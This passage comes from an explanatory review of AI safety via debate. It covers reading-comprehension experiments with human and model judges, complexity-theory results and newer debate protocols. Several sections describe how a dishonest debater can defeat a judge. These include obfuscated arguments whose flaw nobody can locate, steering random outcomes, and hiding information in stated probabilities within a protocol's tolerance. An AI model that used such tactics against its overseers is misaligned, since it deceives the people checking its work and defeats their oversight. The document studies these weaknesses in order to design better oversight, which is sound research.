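The passages raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, although Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. The condition with passages but no arguments is already partly a debate, because two opposed writers chose the passages. It resembles the quotation-only debates in which Khan and colleagues' model judge did best. Adding commentary made that judge less accurate too.

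A survey of 91 of the judges supports this. Those who said they read the passages were more accurate, but saying they read the arguments made no difference. Nearly a quarter mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments misled people because the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the other's mistakes. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the result, since most judges answered before the 90-second limit, and limits between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in a pilot.

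### Adding a reply

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested this idea. The researchers hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. To get better judges, they kept the 16 most accurate of 32 freelancers, and they gave them five minutes for each judgement. The judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the replies. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and the quoted passages but no arguments.

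Judges could also abstain. One pay scale made answering worthwhile only if they were at least 60% sure, and a stricter one only if they were at least 75% sure. The table shows their answers after the replies.

| Pay scale and material | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, passages only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60%, passages and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
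| 75%, passages only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75%, passages and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

None of the differences between having arguments and not having them was statistically significant. Poorly written arguments are probably not the cause. On a sample of four stories, the researchers rated each kind of argument above 7 out of 10 on average, and found that 85% to 90% of the replies clearly answered the opposing argument.

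One of the questions shows what a judge gains from having the text. It asks what an alien ship is mainly concerned about. The correct answer is delivering its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and the opponent replied that the masters were "likely bounty hunters from context clues". A judge with the story on her screen can search for the phrase and confirm in seconds that it isn't there, which she couldn't do if the story were hidden.

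### Practised debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues changed most of this set-up. Their 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The judge never saw the story. She gave a probability for each answer before the debate and after every round, could question the debaters, and decided when to end the debate.

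The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability she assigned to the true answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. A judge who continues twice scores −0.25 if she ends with 90% on the true answer and −3.42 if she ends with 90% on the false one. The rule rewards honest probabilities, and the small penalty for each round discourages her from continuing until she has seen the whole story.

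| | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

A judge who stopped at the start with 50% on each answer would score −1, and judges beat that score on average only in debates between people. After sessions with GPT-4, judges were right about four times in five but still averaged below −1. The logarithmic scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and judges in all four conditions were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure.

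Michael and colleagues asked the human debaters, who had read the story, how sure they were that the official answer was correct, and from this estimated that a perfect judge would be right 92.5% of the time. If a judge without help would be right half the time, debate closed (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), or 80%, of the gap between that judge and a perfect one.

The ten-point lead over consultancy is less certain, with a p-value of 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates. By then the judges had more practice, which probably helped consultancy more than debate, though the group of participants had also changed.

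### What changed between the studies

The text was visible in the two studies that found no benefit and hidden in the one that did, but the studies also differed in several other ways, so hiding the text may not explain the different results.

| | One-turn study | Two-turn study | Hidden-story study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge can read | Whole story, 90 seconds | Whole story, 5 minutes per judgement | Only quotations, no time limit |
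| Who argues | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| Length | One argument each | One argument and one reply | Until the judge stops |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Compared with | Story and passages | Story and passages | A single consultant |

Michael and colleagues list three of these differences. Their debaters always had to expect another round, which may have discouraged lies. Their judge could ask for clarification. Their judge also depended more on the debaters, whereas a judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the arguments, and so pay little attention to the arguments.

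Later experiments cast some doubt on whether longer debates and judges' questions help. Khan and colleagues found that judges' questions did not improve accuracy, and that model judges did best after one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports equal accuracy after one turn and two. But all of these debates were between AI models, and skilled people may make better use of a second round.

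The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the best passages from both sides. Such a judge is right about three quarters of the time, so arguments can add little. Michael and colleagues asked whether a judge who has only the experts to go on does better with two opposed experts than with a single consultant who lies half the time. Both answers can be correct. The arguments in the early studies might well have beaten a consultant, and the New York debaters might have added nothing for a judge who had the story.

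In the sessions with GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy, even though the story was just as hidden as in the human debates and the judges could ask just as many questions. Hiding the text therefore doesn't guarantee debate an advantage. Judges who began near 50% were right about 80% of the time after either procedure, so a single consultant who quoted the story could produce much of the improvement that was possible.

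To isolate the effect of access to the story, researchers would have to show the same debates to judges with and without it. The two-turn study came close in its pilot, where judges answered first without the story and then again after up to five minutes with it. But Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to choose judges and set the time limit, not to measure the effect of access.

### Three tasks with a hidden article

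Kenton and colleagues tested debate more widely, with AI models in every role. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and the judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Gemini Pro 1.5 also played all the debaters and consultants in the main experiments. Debates had three rounds. For each argument, a separate call to the same model picked the most persuasive of four drafts.

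In three of the tasks, the judge couldn't see the article:

- QuALITY, with the questions that Khan and colleagues had selected.
- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short Wikipedia articles. A model may already know many of the answers.
- A version of GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The hidden article is an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

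The science task is unusually favourable to the honest debater. Both debaters have to quote from the expert's explanation, so the dishonest one has to support a wrong answer with a text written to explain the correct one.

Across the three tasks combined, GPT-3.5 and both Gemini models were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or when answering alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better after a debate than alone. But all four judges were most accurate when they read the article themselves. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses the information better by reading it directly than by hearing it from debaters.

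Part of the difference may come from training. The researchers suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers mostly tune them to answer questions directly. That might explain why Gemma benefited from an article but not from two debaters quoting it. If so, some training in judging debates could narrow the gap.

The researchers then had the AI argue for the answer it believed was correct. After reading the article, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly 88% of the time. On these tasks, judges were more accurate with a lone consultant that chose its own side than with a debate, because the consultant was usually right and judges tended to agree with it. When the AI had chosen wrongly, however, judges noticed the mistake much more often in a debate. A developer who mainly wants to catch the AI's mistakes might therefore still prefer debate.

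In Khan and colleagues' main test, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 75.6% when a debate replaced the story. The median story has about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which GPT-4-Turbo could read in one go. A judge like this needs the debate only because the story is hidden, and the debate makes up for only part of the lost accuracy.

### What makes a question hard

The HARD label in QuALITY depends on hurried readers getting a question wrong, so it mostly measures how difficult the evidence is to find. Readers with unlimited time told Pang and colleagues that 81% of HARD questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, compared with 74% of the easier ones.

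Debaters who have read the whole story can remove this kind of difficulty by quoting the right paragraph. A question can also be hard because the judge can't follow the reasoning even when she has all the evidence, but the HARD label doesn't measure that.

Michael and colleagues made the test harder for the honest side by using the most tempting wrong option and dropping questions that a single quotation could settle. Kenton and colleagues picked the wrong option at random for most of their other multiple-choice sets, which is likely to produce some wrong options that are easy to refute.

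In the one-turn study, people with only the story did worst on questions where the wrong option had tempted careful readers alone. Adding quoted passages almost closed the gap between these questions and the others, and adding arguments widened it again slightly. Parrish and colleagues doubt that the gap arose because these wrong options led to better arguments, since it also appeared without arguments. They have no convincing explanation for it.

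#### Unanimous readers and provable answers

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both kept only questions for which every careful reader had chosen the official answer. This rule also affects which kinds of question remain.

In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues reread the arguments for four stories and noticed two types of question. In the first, one answer is clearly correct and the other is false. Honest writers could point to facts, while their opponents were at a strong disadvantage because they had to lie or take passages out of context. The second type requires interpretation, for example of a story's mood. Both answers could be defended, the correct one was only the better of the two, and the arguments were about equally convincing. Readers are more likely to disagree on questions of interpretation, so a rule that demands unanimity removes more of them.

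Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 questions are factual and 30 are interpretive, and that judges are right after 90% of debates on the factual questions and 60% on the interpretive ones. Their overall accuracy is 81%. If the filter removes 20 of the interpretive questions and none of the factual ones, accuracy rises to about 86%, even though the debates have not improved.

Filtering doesn't remove every doubtful question. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debaters rated 10% of the official answers as completely arguable and another 3% as more likely wrong than right. Faulty questions contributed to 13% of the wrong verdicts. The true answer would probably have a smaller advantage on an unfiltered set, partly because some questions would have no clear true answer.

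### Is debate just a way of finding evidence?

These results suggest that debate mainly helps by finding the relevant parts of a text. People who had the story benefited from the quoted passages but not from the arguments, and model judges did better when given the article than after any debate. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gains across the QuALITY experiments come from retrieving evidence and not from better checking of claims, since debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. Similarly, in Perez and colleagues' experiments, a simple program that took no side achieved much of what the competing agents did.

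Kenton and colleagues found similar signs in Khan and colleagues' data, where accuracy didn't rise with more rounds. Judges may therefore be able to answer these questions after the opening statements. If so, the question set gives debaters little chance to benefit from exposing each other's errors, which is supposed to be debate's main strength.

But the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. In Michael and colleagues' sessions, human consultants quoted more new text per round than two human debaters together, 402 characters against 362. Over a whole session, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story and debaters 3.5%. But judges were less accurate after consultancies, where nobody was looking for passages against the consultant. Michael and colleagues also point out that an opponent makes unquoted claims more believable, because a claim the other side can't refute is more likely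 to be true. Debate may still help here mainly by retrieving evidence, but retrieval works better when two opposed parties do the searching.

#### Texts that are too long to read

Supporters of debate can also reply that retrieval is what a judge needs when a text is too long for her to read. In Michael and colleagues' study, a human debate ran to about 1,000 words and the average story to 5,000, so reading the debate instead saves a person perhaps a quarter of an hour. A debate could save months with a company's email archive or the records of a long lawsuit, which no judge could read in full.

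Some evidence supports this. The hurried judges in the one-turn study couldn't read 5,000 words in 90 seconds, and the quoted passages helped them. BERT, the judge in Perez and colleagues' experiments, also did better on long passages with the competing agents' sentences than with the full text. In both cases the judge had the source but couldn't make full use of it. The judges in Kenton and colleagues' study, by contrast, could take in the whole article and did best when they had it.

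The results from short stories may not hold for archives, though. If nobody can read the whole archive, nobody can measure the ceiling or easily tell whether both debaters missed the decisive document. The honest debater has to find that document among far more material, while its opponent needs only a few plausible ones, and a large archive contains more of those. On questions that depend on the balance of the evidence, more material helps the dishonest debater, as in the coin example when the number of coins rose from nine to 99.

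Someone supervising an AI that works on an archive would usually have access to the archive too. She couldn't read it all, but she could open any document a debater quoted and read the pages around the quotation. Parrish and colleagues' judges were in much the same position, as they could click on a passage to see it in context, and arguments didn't help them. However, the debaters in that study were freelance writers who exchanged at most one reply. None of the later experiments with hidden stories repeated this test with practised debaters or stronger models, so it isn't clear whether skilled argument would help a judge who can look up the quotations herself.

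## Debates settled by checking a single step

In the experiments on hidden stories, the judge weighs a whole debate and picks the side that looks stronger. In the theoretical case for debate, she has less to do. Irving and colleagues describe debates in which each exchange narrows the disagreement, until only one step remains and the judge can check it herself. They used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take, to work out which questions such a debate could settle.

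### What two competing advisers add

Complexity theorists count a task as manageable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Comparing every name on a list with every other is manageable because doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. P is the class of questions that a judge can answer alone with a manageable amount of work.

NP is the class of questions where a single adviser can help a judge by showing her something she can check. A headteacher may be unable to devise a timetable without clashes for sixty classes, but if an adviser hands her one, she can check it for clashes in an afternoon. She doesn't have to trust the adviser, because a bad timetable fails the check. If the question is whether a timetable is the best one possible, the adviser has nothing to show her that is as easy to check.

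An opponent can help a judge with a question that has too many possible answers to check. In an example by Irving and colleagues, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every place in the world, because an opponent that knew of a better one would have named it. The debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and that path is informative only because both debaters choose their replies well.

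Each further exchange lets the debate settle questions that seem to be harder still. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, a judge doing a manageable amount of work can always get the right answer to any question in PSPACE when both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. There are too many possible games to search them all, but two perfect players can settle the question by playing once, and a novice can see who won.

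Irving and colleagues compare P, NP and PSPACE with ways of training AI. Learning from answers that people supply corresponds to P, learning from people's ratings of the model's own answers corresponds to NP, and debate corresponds to PSPACE. In the first two cases, the judge's ability limits what people can supervise, while with debate the limit would be the models' ability. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, and don't expect any trainable model to answer every question in PSPACE.

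### Finding one false entry among 1,024

Suppose a ledger holds 1,024 whole numbers. Both debaters have read it, but the judge has time to look up only one entry. One debater, the claimant, says that the entries add up to 51,500. The true sum is 51,200. Each round of the debate then goes as follows:

1. The claimant states a subtotal for each half of the entries in dispute.
2. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the figure the claimant is defending. If they don't, the claimant loses.
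3. The opponent names a half whose subtotal is wrong, and the debate continues with that half alone.

The table follows a debate in which the claimant has put the whole error of 300 on entry 700.

| After round | Entries in dispute | Claimant's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 51,500 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 26,000 | 25,700 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 13,200 | 12,900 |
| 5 | 673 to 704 | 1,890 | 1,590 |
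| 9 | 699 to 700 | 395 | 95 |
| 10 | 700 | 340 | 40 |

The judge looks up entry 700, finds 40 there, and rules against the claimant. She has done ten additions and read one entry.

The claimant could have put the error somewhere else, but could not have removed it. Its two subtotals must add up to the sum it claimed, and two correct subtotals would add up to the correct sum. If the claimed sum is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too. The same holds in every later round, so if the opponent always picks a wrong half, after ten halvings it is contesting a false figure for a single entry.

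If the claimant's sum is right, the claimant can give correct subtotals throughout, so the opponent never has a false figure to contest. With perfect debaters, the true side wins every time, a truth advantage of 100 points, even though the judge reads only a thousandth of the ledger.

A liar's best remaining option is to spread the error over all the entries so that the last falsehood is hard to notice. If the opponent always picks the half with the larger error, at least half of the remaining error stays in dispute each round, so at least 300/1,024, or about 0.29, is left at the end. In a ledger of whole numbers, any error is at least 1, and the judge will see it. If the entries were measurements that she could read only to the nearest unit, she might miss an error as small as 0.29.

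Doubling the ledger adds only one round, so a million entries take twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues apply this method to counting prime numbers. A dispute about how many of the first billion numbers are prime would take thirty rounds, and the judge would then test one number. They also apply it to a long simulation, where the claimant states what the simulated system looks like halfway through and the opponent says which half contains the mistake.

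### What can go wrong

The argument assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which no real model does. With a single false entry, an opponent that picks the correct half 90% of the time gets through all ten rounds without a mistake in only 35% of debates, and one that is right 99% of the time does so in 90%. Once the opponent makes a wrong choice, the claimant is defending a true figure and will win.

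An honest claimant can also lose this way. If a claimant with the right sum miscalculates one subtotal, they must get the other wrong too for the two to add up, and the opponent can follow either mistake down to a false entry. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to perfect play will still try to be honest and fail only by missing some arguments, but they admit they have no solid argument for this.

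The opponent must also be able to find the error. In the ledger this takes only addition, but some false arguments contain a flaw that neither debater can locate, even when they are equally skilled. An opponent that has to guess at every round reaches a single false entry once in 1,024 debates. A much stronger claimant may also lie in ways that its opponent can't expose, so Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model on both sides.

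When a debate comes down to a single claim, the judge has to be right about that claim. If she misjudges one such claim in ten, at least one debate in ten goes wrong, however well the debaters play. Three judges who each err that often, but independently, would reach the right majority verdict 97% of the time. Their errors may not be independent, however. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes, and judges who share a belief will tend to make the same mistake.

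The final claim may also involve ideas that the judge has never encountered. In another example by Irving and colleagues, the dispute comes down to four statements in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree on the first three, but one denies that the fourth follows from them. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that it does. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and experiments are needed to test how well people judge such steps.

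Finally, the judge needs something to check. If nobody shows her how a coin landed, a debate about whether it came up heads gives her only claims she can't verify, and narrowing the dispute doesn't help. The same would be true of the ledger if she couldn't open it.

Checking a single step can also fail when the debate is about a simulation with random steps. A liar can choose outcomes that each look plausible but together are extremely improbable, like a coin landing heads a hundred times in a row. The judge finds nothing wrong with any single toss. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018.

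### The honest debater's work and the judge's time

The 2018 theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power. Real models don't have that, and under the theorem exposing a lie could still take far more computation than telling it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that avoid this imbalance. They proved that an honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem directly, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If the solution takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T × log T. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work.

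One of their protocols skips the halving. The claimant writes out every step of its solution, the opponent picks one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step against the earlier ones it relies on. In the ledger debate, the claimant would write down all its subtotals at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this kind of debate cross-examination because each side can also question separate copies of the other that cannot coordinate their answers. This is easy with language models, since a developer can run the same model again without showing it the earlier messages.

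Doubly-efficient debate requires the claimant to be able to write out the whole argument in a form that a person with enough time could check. It therefore can't settle questions whose full justification is far too long to write down, which the 2018 version could in principle settle.

#### Human judgement as a limited resource

Many steps in a real argument are matters of judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle, a term from complexity theory for something that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training. Only the judge's check calls on a real person, so the human time needed is measured by the number of questions the judge asks. For a fixed kind of problem, this number stays constant however long the contract is.

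People can disagree about the answer to a question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the claimant state how likely a person is to answer yes. In their example, the claimant reviews the literature step by step to determine whether caffeine improves learning in college students. At one step it leaves out a study, stating a probability of ¾ that a person would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent objects, human raters answer that one question. The claimant wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to ¾, and otherwise the opponent wins.

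When the review depends on a random outcome, each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine the outcome. Neither debater can steer it as long as the other chooses its number fairly. This prevents the trick with the hundred heads.

The number of questions for the judge grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in individual judgements can shift the final answer. If an argument needs a person to approve each of 100 steps, K is about 100, because lowering every approval rate from 100% to 99% lowers the chance that all the steps pass to 37%. The method saves effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. Even with K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it tests the claimant's probability to within 1/600. Any practical version would have to be far less strict.

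Leniency has a drawback too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses this protocol and finds that a debater can slightly alter its stated probabilities, within the tolerance, so that they carry information about an unrelated matter. The debater can do this in every round and still win, so the information builds up over a long debate even though the verdict is correct.

#### Why not use one adviser?

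Complexity theorists have long known that a single adviser can prove any claim in PSPACE to a judge who can ask random questions. This method works only when the problem has an exact mathematical description, and it fails when some steps consult a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this limitation as the reason for having two debaters.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs debaters of equal ability with the right incentives, at least one of whom tells the truth. They designed proofs that need only one adviser, for questions whose answer would stay the same if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. The judge can then rely on spot checks. If the answer could be wrong only when at least 5% of the judgements are false, 60 random checks would miss all the false ones less than 5% of the time. The ledger's exact sum doesn't qualify, since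 one false entry changes it, and 60 random checks would find that entry only about 6% of the time. Chen and colleagues consider their condition natural, because nobody should rely on a conclusion that fails if any one of many fallible judgements is wrong. They also cite a proof that no method with a single adviser can handle every problem that consults a black box. For exact problems like the ledger, it still helps to have an opponent who can point to the false entry.

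### How few questions are enough

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much of a debate the judge has to read. They measured this in bits, the zeros and ones that encode the debate and the question.

They use the method in which the claimant writes everything down. In the ledger debate, the claimant could be wrong in any of 1,023 additions or 1,024 entries, and the opponent can name any one of these 2,047 places with 11 bits. The judge then reads the three numbers in that addition or looks up that entry. In general, if a calculation consists of s elementary operations on single bits, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, she must read at least log₂ n bits. Letting her choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most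 three bits.

They conclude that a debate about an input of a million bits needs only about 20 checks, however complex the question. This is really the lower limit, since by their own formula a calculation of a trillion operations could need 43. That is still very few, but the claimant would have to write out a trillion intermediate results, and the judge would still have to get her one check right. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

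#### When the opponent cannot tell which part is false

The count is so low because the opponent is assumed to know which step is flawed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. One debater divides a claim into sub-claims, and the other only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The first debater then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate a flaw, the first debater has no reliable way to benefit from it. The protocol accepts true claims only if some argument for them is stable, so that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. Its protection against false claims holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

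The first version's definition of stability was faulty, which made the main theorem wrong. A version dated July 2026 corrects the error, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired. The three also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let the opponent choose a sub-claim at random.

In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject support it, and the claimant says that two thirds do. If most do not, at least a sixth of the papers must be falsely listed as support. A paper drawn at random from the claimant's two thirds is then false support at least one time in four, so the opponent doesn't need to know which papers are falsely listed. But if the claimant says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false one overturns the majority, and a random draw may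 find it only one time in 50. The protocol therefore lets the opponent win at once by showing that the claimant's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Such a rule would help with the novella about the clerk and the mayor, in which ten of the forty scenes are kind and thirty are mocking. Suppose the debaters agree that the majority decides, and that an argument is acceptable only if checking one scene at random from those it claims are kind would expose a false argument at least a quarter of the time. A liar who claims that 21 scenes are kind loses immediately, because correcting one scene would undo the majority. To pass the test, the liar has to claim at least 27 kind scenes. At least 17 of those are mocking, so one random check exposes the lie at least about 63% of the time.

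The rule also defeats some true claims. A debater who correctly says that 21 of the forty scenes are kind loses unless it can find a sturdier argument.

If the sub-claims rest on further sub-claims, the chance of exposing a lie shrinks at every level. Li and colleagues prove that a debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the greatest sensitivity the rule allows (4 in the examples above) and d is the number of levels. With 99 sub-claims per claim, ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64. At 1 in 64, the debaters would have to repeat the debate about 190 times to be 95% sure of catching a lie, but checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 checks. In the ledger, both subtotals must be right, so ρ is 2. With ten levels, the guaranteed chance is 1 in 1,024, the same as from checking one entry at random.

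Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better on the same argument as long as human judgement is a black box, which is why they call their protocol instance-optimal. This limit applies to the total number of questions that the judge and an honest opponent put to human judgement. A doubly-efficient debate can still use just one question to the judge, but its debaters have to work through the whole tree of sub-claims. The choice of protocol therefore decides how much of the searching the judge has to do. Li and colleagues' protocol uses more questions, but it guarantees that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does.

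### Judges who read the whole debate

The experiments on hidden stories have little of this structure. In the main test by Khan and colleagues, judges read up to 900 words of argument and gave an overall verdict. Debaters could defend several points at once, or drop one and move on. Under the 2018 proposal, a debater concedes by switching to a new line of argument, and loses if one of its points is shown to be wrong. The pixel game came closer to the theory, because the liar had to commit to a digit and the judge saw only checked evidence.

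In theory, a longer debate can settle harder questions because each round narrows the dispute. A QuALITY question that one quoted passage can settle is more like a problem in NP, so extra rounds do little to narrow the dispute further.

Most questions about stories are also hard to divide. In the ledger, the rules of addition guarantee that if a sum is wrong, at least one of its halves is wrong. No such rule connects Oda's reason for selling her boat to the letter, the handshake and the barometer. Li and colleagues require all parties to agree beforehand on how the sub-claims determine the answer, but readers of a story often disagree about exactly that.

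Disputes about code are easier to narrow to a single step. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine one debater submitting a large change to a program and the other reviewing it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The programmer traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the program.

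A judge who reads the whole debate also reads all the liar's commentary, and GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately with that commentary than with quotations alone. But such a judge can also forgive a slip. Honest debaters sometimes made false statements that their opponents exposed, as in some of Michael and colleagues' human debates. If one exposed error always decided the debate, the honest side would lose whenever it made such a slip, even in cases where the judges in these experiments overlooked or forgave it.

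None of the theoretical papers from 2023 to 2026 tests its protocol on real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether debates between language models can be settled with as few checks as the theory predicts.

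## False arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

When a debate ends with the judge checking a single step, it exposes a liar only if the opponent can steer it to the faulty step. Sometimes the opponent doesn't know which step that is. Suppose an inventor presents a forty-page design for a wheel that turns forever without fuel. A physicist knows that it can't work, because energy doesn't come from nothing, but she might need weeks to find the mistake. If the judge will check only one step, she has to guess which one to dispute.

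In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this kind of case an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The argument has so many steps that a few random checks would probably miss the bad ones. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

### How the problem arose in debates between people

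Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges, starting with the debate design proposed in 2018. They kept revising the rules as dishonest debaters found ways around them. Some dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the researchers made both sides list their claims and continue the debate on one disputed claim. Others combined true claims to suggest something false, so the researchers let the honest debater argue about which answer the claims supported.

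The debates also needed a rule for probabilities. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the liar says 99.99%. The liar looks more accurate whenever the claim is true, which is 98 times in 100, so training debaters to win would teach them to overstate. Barnes and Christiano proposed scoring the probabilities with a heavy penalty for false certainty. Under a logarithmic score, like the one Michael and colleagues used for their judges, the honest debater does better on average.

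None of these repairs stopped liars from building long arguments with a hidden flaw. The published examples concern an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree of claims, with the answer at the top and supporting sub-claims at each level below. Near the top, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no easier way to find it than reading the whole tree.

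They also explain how a liar can construct such an argument. The liar picks a sub-claim that an honest debater might plausibly make and that would support the liar's answer, but that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The liar argues for it, then repeats the procedure many times. The liar ends up either defending something true or holding enough false premises that the false answer follows easily. Knowing that the answer is wrong doesn't help the opponent much, because each sub-claim is still about as likely to be true as false.

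Barnes and Christiano say that a dishonest debater can often make a false argument whose flaw nobody can locate, but some of their debaters had helped them think through problems with the rules and so knew where to look for weaknesses. Such arguments matter less in free conversation, where a liar can also be vague or change the subject.

### Why the honest debater cannot name the faulty step

Someone can be sure that an argument fails without knowing where. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long, has any factors besides 1 and itself. A quick test shows that it does, without revealing them. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that it works. The liar picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

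At least one of the liar's two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The liar can split each range again, and the opponent has to guess again. Halving the range of possible smaller factors until one candidate is left would take about a thousand rounds. The liar can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that one of its steps must be wrong without identifying which.

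Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. The judge could then count the liar's failure to find a mistake in the honest proof as evidence for it, while giving little weight to the honest debater's failure to find a factor. The same reasoning applied to Tomas, where an unquoted scene counted as evidence only because the opponent would probably have found it. In harder cases, the honest debater can't show the judge how easy a flaw would be to find. Its confidence may come from many similar examples that it can't lay out in a debate. A judge also has reason for caution because people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

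Barnes and Christiano think human experts can be rightly 90% confident of far more answers than they could justify, in a reasonable time, through steps a layperson can verify. An AI system may have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people can check may be far too long for the AI to write out, even when the version the AI uses is short. If the length of the checkable version were the cube of the AI's own, 1,000 steps would become a billion. That would rule out doubly-efficient debate. A debate that explores only a few branches would still be possible, but it would have to rely on the debaters to choose the right ones.

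### One flaw in a hundred steps

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong. The judge can check any step perfectly but has time for only one, and neither debater can tell her which one to check. A random check exposes the liar 1% of the time.

An honest argument of the same length passes the check every time. If the judge accepts whatever passes, she accepts 100% of the true arguments and 99% of the false ones, and no rule based on one random check can give the truth more than this advantage of one percentage point. If she rejects all long arguments out of suspicion, she rejects the true ones as well, and the advantage falls to zero.

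The judge could have settled the question by checking the right step, but someone had to find that step first. The truth advantage here is the chance that anybody finds the flaw, just as in the question about Tomas it was s, the chance that a debater finds the decisive scene.

The chance of catching the liar rises only in proportion to the number of steps the judge checks. Fifty checks expose the liar half the time, and reaching 95% takes 95 checks, by which point she has read almost the entire argument. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone with enough computing power to check that many steps doesn't need a clever debate, since both debaters could write out their full arguments for a model trained to check steps as a person would.

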